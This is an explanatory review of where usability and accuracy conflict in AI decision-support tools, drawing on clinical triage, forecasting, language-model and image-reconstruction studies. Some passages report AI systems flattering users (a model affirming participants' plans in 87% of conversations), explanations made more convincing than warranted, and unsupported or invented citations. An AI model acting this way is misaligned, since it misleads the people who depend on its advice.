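# Usability and accuracy in AI decision-support outputs: where they conflict and how to evaluate them

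## What makes advice usable and what makes it accurate

AI decision-support tools advise people who have to make a decision. A doctor might get a risk score, a farmer a rain forecast, and a tenant a chatbot's answer about a lease. This advice, the tool's decision-support output, should be usable, meaning that people can easily understand and act on it, and it should be accurate. A good design often achieves both. But some features that make advice easy to act on, such as a confident tone, a short answer, or a single recommendation, can make it less accurate or hide how uncertain it is.

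Many people arrive at emergency departments with chest pain, a minority of them are having a heart attack, and a doctor has to decide whom to keep. If a tool estimates one patient's risk at 12%, its designers can display that number or an instruction, which will be "send home" or "keep for another test" depending on where they set the cut-off. The instruction takes a second to read, but it omits the fact that about one in eight patients with this score is having a heart attack. Displaying the number gives the doctor that information but leaves them with more work.

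*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations* (Doudesis, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool of this kind, CoDE-ACS. It combines the blood level of troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, with age, sex, time since the symptoms began and other clinical facts to give a score from 0 to 100 that corresponds to the patient's probability of a heart attack. Scores below 3 are classed as low probability, 3 to 60 as intermediate, and 61 or above as high. A patient who scores 12 and one who scores 59 are both in the intermediate band, and both should have a second blood test.

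### Usability and its components

The standard definition of usability comes from ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the results relative to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is the extent to which the user's physical, mental and emotional responses meet that user's needs and expectations.

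ISO's definition of usability therefore already includes accuracy. By that definition, a triage tool that leads doctors to send heart attack patients home has poor usability, even if it is quick and pleasant to use. The supposed conflict between usability and accuracy is mostly between accuracy, which is part of effectiveness, and the other two components, efficiency and satisfaction. However, ISO defines effectiveness by whether users reach their goals, which depends on more than the accuracy of the output. A doctor can still reach the goal by overruling a wrong score, or miss it by misreading a correct one.

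ISO also treats usability as an outcome of use, so the same display may work well for a cardiologist but poorly for a junior doctor on a night shift. A doctor using a triage tool may be satisfied with it while the patient bears most of the risk. This is one reason to also consider a separate item in the standard, "avoidance of harm from use", which covers harm to anyone affected.

In 2000, Erik Frøkjær, Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk analysed data from one experiment and a selection of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Since one component could not be inferred from another, they advised measuring all three.

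One experiment is weak evidence, but an earlier review of 57 studies found that in about three-quarters of them, people preferred the interface with which they performed best. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, tried to settle the question by asking researchers for their raw data, and obtained usable data from 73 studies. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, effectiveness and satisfaction correlated at 0.164, efficiency and satisfaction at 0.196, and effectiveness and efficiency at 0.247. Effectiveness therefore accounted for under 3% of the variation in satisfaction (0.164 squared). Users' perceptions, such as how fast they thought they had been, generally did not correlate with objective measurements of the same thing.

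*Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009), a replication with a large set of industrial usability tests, concluded that general usability is one underlying construct with an objective and a subjective factor. *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021) reports that the replication found strong correlations at the level of single tasks.

Both samples predate today's AI tools, so neither shows how satisfaction relates to accuracy in AI advice. There is some reason to expect a weak link there. Someone booking a train ticket online can see whether the booking went through, but a doctor who sends a patient home may not learn for days, if at all, whether that was right. Hornbæk and Law's correlations make satisfaction a poor guide to effectiveness, but they are all positive, so they do not suggest that pleasing users generally reduces accuracy.

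### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Accuracy is how often, or how closely, outputs match the truth. The simplest measure is the share of right answers, but it easily misleads. Doudesis and colleagues tested CoDE-ACS on 10,286 patients, 13% of whom had had a heart attack. A tool that displayed "no heart attack" for everyone would have been right 87% of the time while missing every heart attack.

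Such a tool scores poorly on discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had a heart attack than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect tool has an AUC of 1. CoDE-ACS reached 0.953. Doctors can also show good discrimination, by accepting a tool's right advice and rejecting its wrong advice.

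Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* (Natali, Campagner and Cabitza) gives the example of a tool that assigns a clinical outcome an 18% probability. If the tool is well calibrated, the outcome should occur in about 18% of such cases. A tool that assigns a 25% probability to outcomes that occur 10% of the time is overconfident in that range, even if its other probabilities are well calibrated.

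A tool can have either quality without the other. One that displayed "13%" for every chest-pain patient in the CoDE-ACS test would match the overall frequency but would not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite example, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a woman at extremely high risk would get advice against the more extensive operation.

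The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, combines both qualities in one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who says 80% has a gap of 0.2 in four cases out of five and 0.8 in the fifth, for a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. One who says 100% has no gap in four cases and a gap of 1 in the fifth, for a score of 0.20, so the more decisive forecast scores worse.

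If the true frequency is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term measures how unpredictable the event is for someone who knows only its frequency, and no choice of *q* changes it. The second term is the penalty for stating a value other than the true frequency, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

| Stated probability of an event that happens 80% of the time | Share right, reading anything above 50% as "yes" | Expected Brier score |
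| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The middle column does not distinguish the three forecasters, but the Brier score does. It penalizes underconfidence as much as overconfidence, so a forecast of 60% scores as badly as one of 100%, and caution alone earns no credit.

Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no other forecast can beat the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the share of right answers fails this test at most cut-offs doctors would use, as does every other measure that depends on sorting cases into yes and no. A developer who tunes a tool to such a measure may make its probabilities worse. CoDE-ACS had a Brier score of 0.053, which is hard to interpret without a baseline. Stating 13% every time would score about 0.11.

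A tool may also abstain, or decline to answer. Abstention makes accuracy figures harder to interpret, because a tool that answers only easy cases will score well on them. The intermediate band of CoDE-ACS works somewhat like this. On the first blood test, the tool placed 61% of patients in the low band, where 99.6% had no heart attack, and 10% in the high band, where about three-quarters had one. The other 29% fell in the intermediate band and needed a second test. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much harm forcing an answer would have done.

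Over-reliance, or automation bias, is following AI advice when it is wrong. It is easy to confuse with uptake, the share of cases in which users follow the advice. Suppose a tool is right in 80 cases out of 100 and its users follow it in 80. Uptake is 80% whether they followed all the right advice and none of the wrong, or chose at random and followed the tool in about 64 cases where it was right and about 16 where it was wrong.

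### Where the conflicts arise

Simplicity conflicts with information when a shorter output leaves out something the decision depends on. *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, a 2026 review, gives an example from troponin testing. Guidelines use a fixed cut-off, but a level one and a half times the upper limit points to a heart attack much more strongly in a young man with sudden chest pain than in an older woman with kidney disease. CoDE-ACS keeps the full range of values and adds the clinical facts, which lets it place 61% of patients in the low-risk group at the first test, against 27% with fixed troponin cut-offs, while ruling out heart attacks about as reliably. The output can still be one word even when the calculation uses a dozen variables.

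A one-word recommendation takes away the reader's say over the cut-off, which depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse. Van Calster and colleagues explain that doctors often use a 10% cut-off for the ovarian tumour model, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needs. The clinicians they consulted in different countries gave acceptable cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, "perform the extensive operation" is therefore right by one surgeon's values and wrong by another's, and a tool that displays only the recommendation applies one set of values without disclosing it.

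Satisfaction conflicts with accuracy when users like an output for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The extreme form is sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with its user instead of giving good advice. A milder and probably more common problem is that satisfaction does not reflect quality at all. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. Expert reviewers found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had AI help, but median patient satisfaction scores were identical in the two groups. The patients never saw the AI's output, which makes this weaker evidence against satisfaction scores, but a clinic relying on its patient survey would have missed the difference.

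Uptake conflicts with correctness when the advice people will follow is not the most correct advice available. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes two such compromises in AI Consult, the tool in the Kenyan trial. AI Consult is a language model that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible errors. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, chose a fast model over slower reasoning models that do better on hard medical questions, because advice is awkward to act on once the clinician has explained the plan to the patient. Penda also relaxed the rule for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable enough, but there were so many that acting on them all would have changed how the clinics worked.

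### Correct advice that changes nothing

Penda made those compromises because clinicians did not always use the first version of AI Consult or act on its advice. They had to click a button to get feedback, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits. In an internal audit of 100 cases, reviewers rated 85 outputs 4 or 5 out of 5 and judged none unsafe, but they also noted many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct advice. The second version ran in the background and displayed a green tick, a yellow bell that clinicians could ignore, or a red pop-up that they had to acknowledge. Penda also encouraged its staff to use it. Over 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran that study themselves.

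The randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, with an almost identical tool in the same network, was less encouraging. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest, and the panel thought their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a modest benefit, so it cannot show whether better uptake would have improved outcomes.

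The RAPIDx AI trial found a similar result in heart-attack care (European Society of Cardiology [ESC], 2024). It gave AI decision support to emergency departments in six Australian hospitals and compared them with six others. When the tool indicated that patients did not have the kind of heart attack that coronary angiography helps with, doctors ordered this invasive test for 5% of them, compared with 9.4% in the other hospitals. Over six months, however, deaths, heart attacks and unplanned readmissions were about equally common in both groups. The researchers called for greater adoption, which may be the right remedy, but the advice had already changed some decisions and outcomes had not improved. A tool's decision value, the gain in outcomes when people decide with it instead of without it, therefore needs to be measured separately.

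People also reject advice for reasons other than poor usability. Thulin, Myrmel and colleagues (2026) studied a chest-pain protocol that did not use AI at a Norwegian hospital in *Modifiers of the effectiveness of point-of-care troponin testing*. Doctors sent home 66% of the patients who met the protocol's criteria for early discharge. A faster blood test shortened the stay by about 14 minutes when doctors followed the protocol's recommendation, but not when they went against it. The strongest predictor of keeping a patient against the recommendation was the doctor's suspicion of some other serious illness, which the troponin criteria could not rule out, so some of these doctors were presumably right to keep the patient.

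Evaluators need data on what users did with each piece of advice to tell when users were right to reject it, but they seldom collect this data. Of the 50 studies reviewed in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (2026), 64% reported only technical performance. Six reported how often clinicians used the tool, with rates from 45% to 89% of eligible cases.

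## How people judge advice they cannot check

People need some way to tell right advice from wrong. The Norwegian doctors who kept patients in hospital against the protocol's recommendation could examine those patients, but a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease usually has no independent knowledge of the answer. The tenant has to judge it by how confident it sounds, how long it is, how well it reads and whether it cites sources. People may likewise judge maps and images by how realistic the detail looks. These features are useful cues only if they are more common in correct outputs than in wrong ones; otherwise they mislead.

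### Confidence and length

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities match the share of right answers fairly well, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini and Google's PaLM 2, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers, either to exam-style multiple-choice questions or to trivia questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge needed for the exam questions, so they had to rely mostly on the model's explanation.

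In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. For GPT-3.5, their estimates differed from the actual share of right answers by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points for the model's own probabilities. Most of that error came from overestimating the model's accuracy. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6 for all three models. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

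The choice of questions probably exaggerates the overconfidence. To cover the whole range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions does not explain the poor discrimination, because the explanations should still have given some indication of which answers were uncertain.

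The second experiment tested the cues directly. The models wrote nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The third length, about nine words, gave the answer and the level of confidence but no reasons. Participants trusted the answers more when the explanations were longer, but the extra text did not help them pick out the right ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

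The confidence wording also had a strong effect, and this effect can be useful. Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if a model used "I am not sure" only when its probability was low and "I am sure" only when it was high. To do this, they took the estimates they had already collected and kept those in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. The table shows the result. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, so lower is better. For AUC, higher is better.

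| | Model's own probabilities | Users, default explanations | Users, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

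Matching the wording closed much of the gap on both measures. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, both still better than with default explanations.

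In the multiple-choice experiments, matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own more accurate. They answered each question after seeing the model's answer, and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model but had no better answer to give. Doubt is more useful to a doctor who can respond to it by ordering another test.

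All three models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. But the length effect comes from how readers judge explanations, and it may also influence how models write them. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences leads models to write explanations that are too convincing.

### Citations and fluency

Citations should be a better cue than length because readers can check them. But they seem to increase trust even when nobody checks them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants read a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some of the citations were relevant and others were random. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found problems,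 but people who already distrust an answer are also more likely to check it, and the experiment let participants choose whether to check.

An early audit of AI search engines, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), suggested that the conflict between appeal and accuracy could be severe. It tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat on 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. Human annotators rated how fluent and useful each answer seemed, then compared its sentences with the web pages it cited. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. This second measure, called citation precision, tended to be lower when answers seemed more useful (correlation −0.96).

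Liu and colleagues suggested that the correlation arose because some of the search engines copied or closely paraphrased the pages they cited. Copied text usually agrees with its source, which raises citation precision, but it often has little to do with the question or the rest of the answer, which makes it less useful. If so, the annotators sensibly preferred answers that addressed the query. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a value so close to −1 presumably compares the averages of the four search engines, which would give only four data points. It also describes products as they were in early 2023.

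Annotators in the audit generally found the answers fluent, although nearly half the sentences lacked full support, so fluency did not indicate that an answer was well sourced. The audit did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, so it cannot show how much fluency itself adds to trust.

*Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences among answers from AI models that search the web. Users tended to favour answers with more citations. In a statistical model of their choices, irrelevant citations had almost as large a positive effect as citations that supported the accompanying claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

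*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a different pattern in people's judgements of answers to research questions. They preferred fewer but more diverse citations, and marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list, which can happen when a model invents a source. This penalty is compatible with the other study's findings, because people may well penalize the faults they can see and miss those that take work to find. A reader can spot a mismatch with the reference list without leaving the page, but has to open a source to find out that it is irrelevant. The studies still differ on whether people prefer more citations, which seems to depend on the audience or the task.

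### Realistic displays and popular wording

People made the same kind of misjudgement about displays long before chatbots. *Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews a series of studies that Smallman, St. John and their colleagues carried out for the US Navy on screens that show the positions of ships and aircraft. Users strongly preferred realistic displays and expected to do better with them, but they did worse. For example, they preferred small three-dimensional pictures of ships and planes to the flat, abstract symbols that military displays conventionally use, but they identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and visual search.

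One reason is that many aircraft look alike, so realistic pictures of them do too, whereas designers make military symbols easy to tell apart. A three-dimensional picture also makes it hard to distinguish a plane's heading from its angle of climb or descent. Two planes can appear to be flying the same way when one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east. People also underestimate distances in realistic scenes, and the error grows towards the back of the scene.

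People watching a busy screen often miss changes, especially after an interruption, so researchers tested a tool that replayed recent events at high speed. Many participants and fellow specialists expected the replay to help, but participants did worse with it than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. A plain table that listed the important changes cut response times by up to 80% and eliminated misses.

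Smallman and St. John attribute the preference for realism to a mistaken belief about eyesight. People notice only a small part of a scene and fill in the rest, but because seeing feels effortless, accurate and complete, they assume they will take in whatever a realistic picture contains. The researchers also mention a more reasonable motive, the fear that a designer who simplifies a display will leave out something important. The conflict is avoidable, since simplified icons that still resembled the real objects did well on both performance and preference. The article gives few sample sizes, and the researchers designed the winning table themselves, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

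Written advice can produce a similar mismatch. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to decide whether 40 factual claims were true. Participants gave a first answer, could ask for advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles and used each for five claims. One style gave the key evidence, and another set out the reasoning step by step. A third, which the researchers call alternative framing, added plausible but tangential details that distracted from the crucial point. Others used probing questions, left out a key fact or included deliberate absurdities.

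Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Participants ranked alternative framing highest, but its accuracy gain of about 10 percentage points was not statistically significant. Plain evidence and step-by-step reasoning both produced significant gains and ranked in the middle. Even the absurd advice, which in one case described the noble gases as generous members of high society, raised accuracy by about 18 percentage points, though participants did not rank it highly. Confidence rose with all eight styles, including probing questions, which took participants about 18 seconds longer per claim than plain evidence and did not make them more accurate.

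Sabouri and colleagues describe the study as exploratory, and its design limits what it can show. Each claim appeared in only one style, so some differences between styles may come from the claims themselves. Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, so they could have noticed which advice was helping them, although five claims per style gave them little evidence.

When participants explained their preferences, they mostly mentioned speed and ease, and one asked for advice that was "short and sweet". This is compatible with the finding that longer explanations increase trust, because Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an answer was to be right, not how much they liked reading it. A long explanation can be both tedious and convincing, which is a reason to measure satisfaction and trust separately.

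### Whether people dislike uncertainty

Even if confident wording increases trust, people may not dislike uncertainty, and honest advisors may not lose out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took roughly the opposite view in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want" (quoted in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, 2020).

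Evidence for this view comes from Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They showed people two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the correct answer was 159. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) reports that 90% of people still thought the narrow range was better, although only the wide one contained the answer.

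The preference for the narrow range has some justification, even though that range misses the true value. Its midpoint, 145, is 14 away from the truth, while the wide range's midpoint, 175, is 16 away, so anyone who needed a single number would have done slightly better with the narrow range. The wide range also gives the reader very little information.

Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people trade accuracy against informativeness. Their model measures error relative to the precision the advisor claims, as |*t* − *m*| / *g*, where *t* is the true answer, *m* is the midpoint of the range and *g* is its width. This error is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow range and 16/250 = 0.064 for the wide one. A wider range reduces the error but is less informative, and people's preferences depend on both. In this model, a range can also be too narrow. An estimate of "130–132" countries has an error of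 14, compared with about 1.5 for "120–140", and it would have to be far more informative to make up for that.

People who give estimates behave as if they knew what their listeners want. In one of the 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, and only 43% of the ranges did. A typical participant would have needed ranges about 17 times as wide to reach 95%. One possible reason is that listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but learn only later whether it is accurate. *Boundary effect* (2018) similarly suggests that a wide range may look like a better forecast in hindsight than it did at first. Users who never learn the outcome have no chance to revise their judgment, so an advisor who gives false precision may face no consequences.

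Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested the supposed dislike of uncertainty more directly. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events and then rated it or chose between two advisors. In the studies on sport, some advisors said they were "not sure" before naming the likely winner. Others gave the team a 57% chance, called it "more likely" to win, or predicted a range of total points. Participants gave lower ratings to advisors who said they were not sure, but did not mark down probabilities, ranges or "more likely". When choosing between two advisors, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. The one exception, according to Chicago Booth Review, was that people disliked it when an otherwise confident advisor added "probably".

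People may rate advice highly without following it, so the next set of studies measured whether they followed it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People first made their own predictions, mostly of sports scores, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor. At least half also saw a confidence interval, such as a 75% chance that the teams would score between 30 and 60 points. In most of the studies, they then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus.

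Adding an interval to the model's forecast raised uptake in 11 of the 12 studies. The increase was usually small, and it was statistically significant in seven studies. In the largest study, participants chose the model's forecast over their own 33.1% of the time when it came with an interval and 30.4% when it did not. In another study, uptake rose by about six points whether the interval covered 75% or 95% of the likely outcomes.

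These findings are compatible if different expressions of uncertainty mean different things to the listener. "I am not sure" describes the advisor and may suggest that they do not know the subject, whereas "a 57% chance" describes the game and takes some knowledge to give. The range of 50 to 300 countries failed instead because it was too wide to be useful. In the 2023 studies, by contrast, participants saw the interval alongside a best guess, so it only added information. People seem to dislike advisors who sound ignorant and advice that tells them too little, but they accept uncertainty when it is presented as information about the outcome.

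It can be reasonable to rate advice lower when it comes with "I am not sure." Gaertig and Simmons assigned the phrase regardless of how good the advice was, but participants had no way of knowing that. When a tool uses the phrase only for its weaker answers, as in the matched wording that Steyvers and colleagues simulated, the designer wants people to trust those answers less.

Most of these studies were about sport, where everyone knows the outcome is uncertain. The results may not carry over to questions that seem to have a definite answer, such as whether a lease allows pets. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This effect of reflective thinking disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

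An interval can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. In one of the 2023 studies, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants good forecasts and others forecasts with large random errors. Participants followed the good forecasts about eight percentage points more often, but there was no sign that the interval's effect depended on the quality of the advice. In another study, all the advice was random and participants' own predictions were better. Adding an interval still raised uptake from 31.1% to 35.4%, which in this case meant more over-reliance. Evidence that people accept displays of uncertainty therefore does not show that these displays improve decisions.

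### High ratings without a change in behaviour

People can also think highly of advice that makes no measurable difference to what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants. Some had to decide how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. They first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or got no advice. The lottery was real, and the researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

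Participants rated the AI advisor as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by around 0.9 standard deviations or more on each measure, which is large for a psychology experiment. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisors, and more often gave facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It was also more sycophantic, affirming what the participant planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. Participants noticed that the AI agreed with them more. With both kinds of advisor, participants who noticed more agreement tended to find the advisor less manipulative.

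The large gap in ratings did not come with any clear difference in behaviour. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few pounds. It also cannot show whose advice was better, because there is no correct amount to give.

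The most likely reason is that the two kinds of advisor recommended much the same thing. When the model suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. But when the researchers asked it directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to the charity all 20 times.

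## Why realistic images and forecasts can have larger errors

The navy users did worse with the realistic displays they preferred because of how people see, and a better design could avoid that problem. When a model has to fill in missing information, as it does when it sharpens a scan or forecasts a storm, realism can make the output itself less accurate. There is a mathematical proof that realism and accuracy conflict in outputs of this kind.

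### The theorem

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, studied image restoration, in which an algorithm estimates an original image from a blurred, noisy or incomplete version. They distinguish distortion from perceptual quality. Distortion is the average error between the restored image and the original, under any chosen measure of error. Perceptual quality is how close the distribution of the algorithm's outputs is to the distribution of real images. When it is perfect, nobody can tell the outputs from real images better than chance. Perceptual quality does not depend on whether an output matches its original, so a program that ignored a patient's data and displayed a random scan of someone else would have perfect perceptual quality but large distortion.

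In the simplest example, the true value is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and there is no data to tell which. An algorithm that always answers 0 is off by 1 every time. Its mean squared error is 1, the lowest possible, but anyone can tell its output is not real because the true value is never 0. An algorithm that answers +1 or −1 at random produces only realistic values, in the right proportions. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2.

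An algorithm can also compromise between the two by answering +*a* or −*a* at random, which gives an error of 1 + *a*², or 1.25 for ±0.5. This fits a general formula for squared error that Freirich and colleagues proved in 2021 and that *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates: *D* = *D*\* + (*P*\* − *P*)². Here *D*\* is the lowest possible error, *P* is the distance between the outputs' distribution and the real one, and *P*\* is that distance for the lowest-error algorithm. In the example, *D*\* and *P*\* are both 1 and *P* is 1 − *a*. Equal steps towards realism add more error as the outputs become more realistic. Moving from 0 to ±0.5 adds 0.25, and moving from ±0.5 to ±1 adds 0.75.

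For images, too, the answer with the lowest squared error is the average of all the images that fit the data, weighted by their probability. The average of many sharp images is usually blurry.

Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the lowest possible error. One way to achieve perfect quality within this limit is to choose an image at random from those that fit the data, according to their probabilities. The true image and the chosen one are then independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance *v*, the average image has an expected squared error of *v*, and the randomly chosen image has *v* + *v* = 2*v*.

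Some problems have a solution that adds less error. In one example, the true values follow a bell curve and the noise is as large as the signal. Stretching the lowest-error estimates until they vary as much as the true values gives perfect perceptual quality and increases the error by about 17%.

The conflict extends beyond squared error. For any measure of distortion, the best achievable perceptual quality improves or stays the same as the permitted error grows. The curve relating them is convex because an algorithm can always choose at random between two others, which averages their errors and leaves its outputs no further from real images than the average of the two. So if the lowest-error algorithm produces unrealistic images, as it usually does when data are missing, any further gain in realism increases the error. Only algorithms near the limit face this trade-off, and a poor algorithm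 can still improve on both counts. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms for enlarging photographs and found none that combined very low error with very high perceptual quality, on any of six error measures. The most realistic ones had nearly twice the lowest squared error.

### Invented detail

A realistic image has to contain detail that the data do not determine, and some of that detail will be wrong. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser et al., 2024) calls realistic details that are absent from the original "hallucinations". It proves that an image restoration method with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

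Their result depends on particular definitions. The data must be lossy, so that no method can fully recover the original. The outputs must match the range of images that fit the data at hand, not just real images in general, which rules out the stretching trick. Uncertainty means the entropy power of the error, a measure of how widely the error is spread. A consistent error doesn't increase it, so an algorithm that made every image too bright by the same amount would have no more uncertainty than one that got the brightness right. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for algorithms without systematic error, the mean squared error is at least as large as this uncertainty, so it can't fall below the minimum uncertainty.

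The theorem does not measure how many details are false either, since the extra spread could be harmless grain or an invented tumour. In experiments on enlarging images and filling in missing regions, hallucinations visibly increased as perceptual quality improved, but the researchers could calculate only an upper bound on the uncertainty.

### Medical scans

An MRI scanner that took every measurement would need several hours per patient, so hospitals take fewer measurements and software reconstructs the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two errors from earlier studies. One reconstruction added a groove to the surface of a brain, and another erased evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. Standard quality scores are poor at catching such errors. *HalluGen* (2025) explains that the scores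 pool errors over the whole image, while a false structure may be small. Researchers have done little to measure how often this happens.

Rassmann, Kügler and colleagues (2025), in *Regression is all you need for medical image translation*, tested how realism affects the accuracy of generated brain scans. They trained a model to turn two common types of brain MRI into a third, FLAIR, which shows white-matter lesions well but takes longer to acquire. The same model could predict the average image in one step (regression) or generate a realistic image in many steps (diffusion). The researchers compared the results with real FLAIR scans. They also used separate software to outline the lesions and compared its outlines with hand-drawn ones.

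| Image | Signal-to-noise ratio, 600 people (higher is better) | Lesion overlap with manual outlines, 52 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 33.66 dB | 58.7% |
| One diffusion sample | 32.66 dB | 56.1% |
| Average of ten diffusion samples | 33.79 dB | 58.5% |
| Real FLAIR scan | – | 59.4% |

A loss of 1 dB corresponds to about 26% more squared error, well below the theorem's ceiling of 3 dB. Averaging ten samples removed the fine detail and produced an image almost identical to the regression image, so the detail was mostly imitated scanner noise, not anatomy. Adding artificial noise to the smooth images improved their realism score.

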